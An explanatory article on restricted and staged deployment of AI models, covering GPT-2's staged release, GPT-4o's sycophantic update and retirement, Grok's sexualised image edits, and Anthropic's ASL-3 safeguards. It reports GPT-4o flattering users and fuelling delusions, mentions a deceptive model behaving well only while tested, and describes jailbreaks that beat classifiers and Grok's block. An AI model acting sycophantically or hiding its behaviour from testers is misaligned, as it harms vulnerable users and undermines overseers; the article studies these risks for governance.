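# Partial acceptance of risky AI model updates through scoped permissions and restricted deployment

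## What lies between approving and rejecting a model change

AI developers often replace or modify their models, and somebody has to judge whether each change is safe enough before it reaches the public. Partial acceptance means approving a change with limits. The developer deploys the new model only for some customers, with some subjects blocked, or without the tools that would let it act on its own.

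A *scoped permission* limits the use of a model or agent to stated users, subjects, tools or actions. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Restricted deployment* means releasing a model to a limited group or for a limited purpose. *General availability* is the least restrictive option, where any customer who signs up gets the model without vetting.

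### What counts as an update, and who decides

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) makes a useful distinction between the model and the system around it. The model is the trained network, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. The system is the product that someone builds from the model, with an interface, data feeds and safety filters. An update can change either one. A developer might train a new model, retrain an old one, or leave the weights alone and give the product internet access.

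Even modest-looking restrictions can matter a great deal. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a company that raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. The model stays the same, but agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run without a break. Startups build products on them, and eventually someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the hourly limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

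O'Brien and his co-authors also worry that small updates may skip the risk assessment that a new model gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes scaling the scrutiny to the change. Under this proposal, outside testers might only need to query the model after a minor update, but they would need a partial view of its internals after a large jump in capability. That seems sensible, although the prompt-limit story suggests that people can't always tell beforehand which changes are minor.

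Solaiman (2023) observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that AI developers largely decide how to release their own systems. Several have since published scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow, but the companies write these policies themselves. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to name the decision-maker before anything goes wrong. In one of their scenarios, the head of the security team consults the playbook and shuts a model down at about five in the morning, without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

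*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, could choose who gets early access. One reason is that testers picked by the developer may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

### Why the answer need not be yes or no

Many abilities are *dual use*, meaning useful for both protection and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers patch them, but it can also help criminals exploit them. If the developer releases the model to everyone, criminals will have it too, and if it shelves the model, engineers lose its help. To help only the engineers, the developer has to treat the two groups differently, and whether it can do so depends on how it distributes the model.

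*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. It argues that a developer who hands out the file can only choose how much information to disclose, and that no amount is right, because the recipient will know either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. In Shevlane's example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot that tended to give offensive replies, but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate replies unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use the model without restriction. The developer also can't take a file back or stop a recipient from passing it on.

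Structured access avoids this by keeping the file on the developer's servers and letting users work with the model remotely. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to escape the use controls. OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 through an online interface, where it treated some uses as generally safe (such as pulling keywords out of a passage), banned others (such as spam), and judged the rest case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could monitor traffic and cut off anyone who broke the rules. OpenAI later judged that this had let it measure and reduce harms better than a more hands-off approach would have. The company was assessing its own policy, but hosting the model did let it measure harms in a way that it couldn't have if users had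 downloaded the file.

A second reason for a middle course is that tests before release miss things. O'Brien and colleagues point out that test methods are still new, that some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems and faces real attackers, and that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Releasing the model to a few people first gives the developer evidence while limiting exposure. This works well for harms that start small, but much less well where a single incident would be a catastrophe, because the developer would learn of the danger only as the damage occurred.

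### The levers

A developer has roughly six ways to limit a model.

- It can limit the users, by admitting only approved people, excluding known abusers or capping the total. For example, the security staff of a bank get a model that is good at finding software flaws, and anonymous sign-ups don't. A programme that gives vetted users capabilities the developer blocks for everyone else is called *trusted access*, and it may have several access tiers with different entry conditions.
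- It can block subjects. Usually a *safety classifier*, a separate AI system, checks requests or answers and stops the ones it judges dangerous, such as an answer containing a viral genome sequence. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions. A virology student's harmless question that gets stopped is a *false positive*, and a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards is a *jailbreak* (a universal jailbreak opens a whole class of harmful behaviour). Some developers soften the block with a *fallback*, handing the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.
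- It can withhold tools. A model without web access or an email account may draft a fraudulent message, but somebody else has to send it.
- It can lower the agent's *autonomy*, which is how much the agent may do before a person must approve. A coding agent might propose a change to a customer database and then wait for an engineer to run it.
- It can keep the model in-house. *Internal deployment* is use by the developer's own staff and systems, before release or instead of it. A company might let its engineers use a new coding model for months while customers stay on the old one. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, though the staff can, and so can whatever agents the company runs on it.
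- It can release in steps. In a *staged release* each planned step is wider than the last: first a few research partners, say, then paying customers with a known purpose, then everyone.

Developers can combine these restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting outside auditors fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) while ordinary customers can't, or limiting the model's autonomy only where the stakes are high.

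O'Brien and his co-authors list five groups of measures: restrictions on users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people use it for, and shutdown. These include finer adjustments, such as reducing the amount of text the model can take into account at once. They call the measures "deployment corrections" because they had in mind a model already on the market that turns out to be dangerous. Developers can also apply the same measures at launch, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents them as points on a spectrum that a developer can combine as needed. All of them require the developer to keep control of access, and O'Brien and his co-authors concede that the restrictions are largely unenforceable for models whose weights anyone can download.

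### Degrees of openness

Solaiman arranges release along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code. Towards the open end outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, and the developer has less control over what people do with it. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher sat at the closed end. (Staged release fits the scheme a little awkwardly, since it is a timetable and the other five levels describe what outsiders can reach.)

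Restrictions on access can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Even without a leak, approved users share passwords and screens. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but an unreliable one for anything people can download.

The usual objection to restricted access is that it lets a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology that they also sell. Shevlane replies that giving everyone the model file lets each person use it as they like but gives nobody a say in how others use it, so open release removes the power to set common rules rather than distributing it. I think this is right as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that developers will use that power well. Shevlane doesn't claim that it does, and suggests that governments or independent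 bodies could set the standards for access.

By 2025 these ideas had become industry practice. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists user verification, tiered access, staged deployment and limits on what a model may access. The Forum describes vetting mainly as a way to give some people more than the public version offers. Medical researchers working on vaccines, for instance, might get a model that talks more freely about pathogens. A scoped permission can therefore loosen a safeguard as well as tighten one. The Forum suggests monitoring people with such privileges more closely, but adds that users who handle classified material might need access without detailed monitoring, so some of the most trusted users could be among the least monitored.

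The Forum's controls for agents are more mechanical: a sealed-off environment with little network access, human approval before code runs, and time limits on unattended work. These matter most if the model itself misbehaves, because they limit the damage even when the other safeguards have failed.

### GPT-2, the first well-known case

The best-known early attempt at a staged release involved GPT-2, a language model that is weak by present standards. OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (or weights), in February 2019 but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the fear that people would use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news articles, impersonation, and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that other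 researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to keep the first group who did so small and give everyone time to discuss it.

OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (The early announcements gave the first three as 117, 345 and 762 million.) *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, says the gaps allowed time to analyse risks and benefits before releasing the next size. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger models under agreements with the company.

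Other groups replicated GPT-2 without waiting for OpenAI, which had spoken with more than five of them by August. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's strategy but kept it private after talking with OpenAI and others, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training the full-size copy at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that the students had no earlier experience with language models. They defended publishing it by arguing that many other people could do the same and that such models are the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

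The evidence was mixed. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". However, the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

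It's unclear what that last finding proves. The danger may have been small all along, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed; OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Other groups had released larger models by November, so the final step held back very little. OpenAI finished the schedule to give the field a complete test case. Many machine-learning researchers had considered the whole affair a publicity stunt, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

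Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2's release as structured access. The smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and OpenAI couldn't control what people did with a model once it had been published.

### A worked example

How much do limits like these buy? The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, from data on how hard the safeguards are to beat and expert guesses about who might try. The simplest version of such an estimate is a multiplication:

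expected incidents = users × share malicious × chance of success

Every number below is invented, and each row covers the same period, say a year.

| Arrangement | Users | Share malicious | Chance of success | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General availability | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 |
| Subject block for everyone | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Vetted users only | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.005 |
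| Vetted users and subject block | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.0005 |

In the first row, 10 malicious users each have a one-in-ten chance of causing an incident, so the expected number of incidents is one. Almost all of vetting's effect comes from turning away 995,000 people, nearly all of them harmless, which is why it looks far stronger than the block. The formula does not count what those people lose.

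The estimate in the table also assumes that the vetted group is as honest as the public. Good vetting would make the group more honest, but poor vetting might make it less honest, since the people with the worst plans have a strong reason to apply. If 1 in 10,000 of the 5,000 were malicious, the expected number would be 0.5, a hundred times the figure in the table.

Stolen access is another gap. Hurel and colleagues list compromised credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among the security risks of giving outside testers access, and both apply equally to customers. If one attacker takes over one vetted account and has the usual 10% chance of success, that adds 0.1 expected incidents, twenty times what the whole vetted group contributes.

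The block also has a weakness, because its 1% is an average over attackers who each have to find a way through. If one of them posts a universal jailbreak online, the chance may go back to 10% for all of them the same day.

A model can also misbehave without a malicious user. Suppose the 5,000 vetted users each give an agent 100 tasks a day, and once in a million tasks the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. That makes about one incident every two days. Vetting users and filtering dangerous subjects do nothing to prevent these incidents, but withholding tools and requiring approval might.

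### Questions to ask of any limit

OpenAI set the limits on GPT-2's release itself, after hearing from its partners. A developer that sets its own limits knows the model best but also has the most to gain from relaxing them.

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it published the factors it was weighing, including how easily people could use each size of the model and how soon others might copy it. In August 2019 it added that a partner's finding or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans. But it never named in advance a result that would stop the next release. Without such a condition, almost any evidence can look good enough when the release date arrives.

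A decision to loosen a restriction can be assessed by the evidence that came before it. Credibility scores and detection tests bear on the risk. Customer demand or a rival's launch may explain the timing, but neither is evidence about the risk. In the prompt-limit scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company lifts its restriction only after several months, once it has identified the people behind the attacks and put tracking in place.

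A developer can't tighten the limit again once the model's weights are on other people's computers, as GPT-2's were. A model on the developer's own servers is easier to restrict or withdraw, at least in principle. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anybody had built much on either. O'Brien and his co-authors expect restricting a model to get harder as customers come to depend on it, since a new restriction can break their products and send them to a competitor. They advise developers to reserve the right to restrict access in customer contracts, and to arrange replacements in advance for the customers an interruption would hurt most.

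## GPT-4o and Grok: restrictions added after an update caused harm

O'Brien and colleagues had warned that restricting a model gets harder once customers depend on it. OpenAI ran into this problem in August 2025 when it withdrew GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. So many users protested that the company agreed the next day to bring it back for paying customers, although it had already acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Five months later, the social network X also used payment as a restriction, after people used its chatbot Grok to sexualise photographs of real people. Both companies added these restrictions only after their products were in wide use.

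### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The cause was probably in the training. OpenAI has a model write answers to prompts, scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval, and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

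The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The engineers then ran an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

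OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH and said it felt off because it praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the team had no score to compare with the A/B test results. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later described this as the wrong call.

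An A/B test is a kind of small staged release. This one gave false reassurance because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. A short test is also poor at finding harm that builds up over weeks, and OpenAI conceded in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had some reason to consider longer-term effects. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

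OpenAI could act quickly because it hosted the model. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. But the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

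The rollback removed the worst version but left a milder form of the same problem in place for months. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Case reports like these can't establish how often the chatbot was the cause, and an update that lasted less than a week can't be mostly to blame.

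OpenAI then announced changes to how it approves updates. It would block a launch over behaviour problems, including deception and an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process. It would also announce even subtle updates, because it had concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". In some cases, volunteers would be able to try a model and comment on it before release, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.

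The alpha phase might well have caught the April problem. The A/B testers had liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users, who are the people who volunteer for trials, complained as soon as they got it. An alpha phase seems less likely to catch harm to people in a fragile state, who may enjoy the flattery and not complain. OpenAI also didn't specify how strong the testers' doubts would have to be to stop a launch, so the decision still rests on the company's judgement.

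### GPT-4o returns for paying users

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users had no notice period and that their old conversations reopened in GPT-5. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and many users found it cold. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 8 August, chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it again.

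OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. These are reasons to keep a product available, but they are unrelated to its safety.

Limiting GPT-4o to paying users probably reduced the total harm, because far fewer people used the model. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day. But the people who remained were the ones most attached to it. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 in 1,000 ordinary users is vulnerable to this kind of harm, compared with 20 in 1,000 of those who seek out GPT-4o. If 0.1% of users keep the model, the number of vulnerable people using it falls to 2% of what it was, but each remaining user is twenty times as likely to be vulnerable.

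Much of that fall would have happened without a fee. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that GPT-5 had become the default and that GPT-4o's users had to pick it from a sub-menu for each new chat. The fee of at least $20 a month also kept out people who couldn't or wouldn't pay, whether they used the model for brainstorming or were being drawn into a delusion by it.

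OpenAI soon added a limit that did try to separate them. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that conversations showing signs such as acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that testing had begun. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

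This restriction tracks risk because it depends on what is happening in the conversation and applies to paying and non-paying users alike. It also extended beyond GPT-4o. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. The restriction's weak point is detection, because a delusion can grow over weeks without any single message that looks like distress. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford lab helped to compare the two models, told the New York Times that even GPT-5 missed harmful patterns over longer conversations.

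GPT-4o's users disliked the routing because they had paid to choose their model and the system now sometimes overrode their choice. At a public Q&A in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said the model was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make its newer models friendlier. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month Altman announced a ChatGPT whose personality "behaves more like what people liked about 4o" (quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026), and said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". There was some evidence for this, since Vasan's lab and Common Sense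 Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But they hadn't tested a warmer version of GPT-5, so their result couldn't show that one would be equally safe.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said publicly that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for and that few people still used the old one. According to the To Vima article, officials said in internal meetings that the company was retiring the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the lawsuits had forced OpenAI to retire the model.

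That tenth of a percent was about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), and possibly hundreds of thousands according to the Wall Street Journal. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and one user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found that people defended the model because of what they had built up with it over long use and because they judged the replacement inadequate. Posts under a campaign's hashtag can't show how common those views were among users generally.

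The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the model remained available through the API, which lets developers build it into their own products. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the regularly updated version from the API on 17 February, leaving a fixed copy from November 2024 as the most recent. That copy predates the updates that caused the trouble.

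### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people could give it a photograph of a real person and a short instruction and get back a sexualised version. Some of the people in the photographs were children. The people pictured often had no part in the conversation, whereas the person at risk from GPT-4o was usually the user, who could stop using it.

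X's first response, at the start of January, was a warning from its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Grok could still do what it had done before. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK’s Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*.

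X first limited the product that week by restricting image editing to paying subscribers, as TechCentral.ie reports. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that this applied to premium subscribers too. X also said it would "geoblock" such images by stopping users from generating them in places where they are illegal. Creating or editing any image through the Grok account remained limited to subscribers, which X called an "extra layer of protection" in a statement quoted by Channels Television's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

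That description has some merit, because a fee turns away casual users and a payment record may make an abuser easier to trace. But until the block of 14 January, anyone willing to pay could still make the images, and the company could not tell from a subscription what a person intended to do. The company also earned income from the feature that was causing the harm. Trusted access programmes vet people's identity and purpose, which are at least relevant to the risk of misuse.

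Blocking by type of image matches the risk much better than blocking by country, because it stops the dangerous request no matter who makes it. A country block follows local law, so someone in a country with no such law could still make an image of a person in a country that has one, and harm that person just as much.

Musk defended Grok's adult-content setting by saying that it allowed only upper-body nudity, in line with what American R-rated films may show. This doesn't answer the complaint, because the people in the photographs, unlike the actors in those films, had not given their consent.

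On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still use Grok in this way despite the block, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the block was easy to bypass. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented. These findings show that the block could fail, but they don't measure how often it did.

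The scale of the harm is uncertain too. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Outsiders can count what appears on X but can't inspect the company's own records, so the figure is better read as an indication of scale than as an exact count. A single total also can't show whether the January limits helped, because that would require counts made in the same way before and after each limit.

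### What the regulators have found

X tightened its limits under pressure from regulators and governments. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by the time X announced the limits two days later, California's attorney general was investigating xAI and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries, according to The Express Tribune (2026). CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called the new limits a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, and that the British data protection regulator opened a separate one.

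The investigations have moved much more slowly than the pressure did. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, records no finding yet on whether X broke the law. Ofcom found that accounts that hadn't proved their age could view some pornography on X. X fixed the flaw when Ofcom raised it, but it wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

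The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when a new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new rule, because the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X was entitled to leave Grok out only if the chatbot is neither part of the platform nor a system related to it. Vergnolle argues that every variant of Grok is one or the other, and wants the Commission to rule that a platform can't choose which of its built-in services to assess.

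## Responsible scaling policies and the release of Claude Opus 4

OpenAI and X added their restrictions after people had been harmed, whereas a developer with a scaling policy tries to set restrictions in advance. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023. When it rewrote that policy, Anthropic (2026) recounted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of the first.

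The policy's first hard case came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nine months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more dangerous models if it couldn't make them safe enough.

### How a test result becomes a release condition

Anthropic's process starts with a capability threshold, a written description of a dangerous ability. The threshold relevant to Opus 4 covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. Staff run many tests, with no fixed passing score, and then judge whether the model has the ability.

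Each threshold comes with required safeguards. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models it was already selling. ASL-3 was stricter and included a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the evidence and safeguards are good enough to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The company then reports on what it did, which from October 2024 meant writing a capability report and a safeguards report and publishing overviews of both.

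Since version 2.0, the policy had required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from a threshold before releasing it under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. A model that failed every biology test could stay at ASL-2, and one that could plainly coach a novice through making a weapon would need ASL-3. A model that passed the easy tests but gave mixed results on the hard ones would also need ASL-3, because nobody could show that it was far from the threshold.

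### What the tests of Opus 4 showed

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report that accompanied its release) describes a trial in which small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about two and a half times as high. Anthropic thought this increase was too close to its level of concern to rule out the danger.

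A written plan doesn't show that someone could make a weapon, though, because growing and handling a pathogen takes practical skill that a grader can't assess on paper. The groups were also small, so the averages are rough. Anthropic said at the time that it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and called its use of ASL-3 precautionary and provisional. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under ASL-2.

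Further testing left the level of biological risk unclear, and Anthropic later described this as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are already out.

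### What ASL-3 restricted

The deployment standard blocked a narrow set of subjects, mainly detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safety classifiers checked both the user's prompt and Claude's answer as the model wrote it. A student could still ask how vaccines work. Anyone could sign up for Opus 4, and the block applied to nearly everyone.

Anthropic had outlined the design in October 2024, with four layers. Access controls would adjust the safeguards to the type of user, and the classifiers would filter conversations as they happened. Slower checks that used more compute would review the conversations afterwards. A model that needed little compute would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The last layer was a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and patching them quickly.

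Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had already tested an early version of the classifiers on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required about 24% more computation. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and 339 people took part. Four got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Because the classifiers could still be beaten, Anthropic paid outsiders to report new jailbreaks.

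Vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, could get an exemption. Anthropic planned to assess applicants on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. The policy allowed this because version 2.0 had set different conditions for different audiences. A model on general release had to withstand intensive attack by testers. A combination of access controls and monitoring was enough for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users.

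The security standard was meant to stop criminals and other outsiders from stealing the weights, since a thief could run the model without classifiers. Anthropic said at launch that it had more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, staff computers could run only approved software, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours.

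Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Previously, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company shouldn't weaken a standard just before it has to meet it.

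Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change in its changelog. The concern at this threshold is that many amateurs will get an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable for amateurs, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in October 2024, and the company cited no new finding to explain why it made the change that week.

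By February 2026 Anthropic considered ASL-3 a success. The policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, other companies had built similar ones for biology, and the costs had been reasonable. In September 2026 the company announced that it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). That suggests the danger isn't purely hypothetical, though it doesn't show how many attempts went unnoticed.

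### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic always described the policy as a living document, and it has revised the text often.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets up the safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allows six months between full evaluations, up from three; sets separate conditions for trusted users |
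| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the commitment to pause with risk reports, a roadmap and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
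| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; lets fewer staff see fully unredacted risk reports |

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could make them safe. The version in force when Opus 4 came out, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), similarly describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

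Both promises had exceptions. Version 1.0 allowed one for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0 went further, saying that if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

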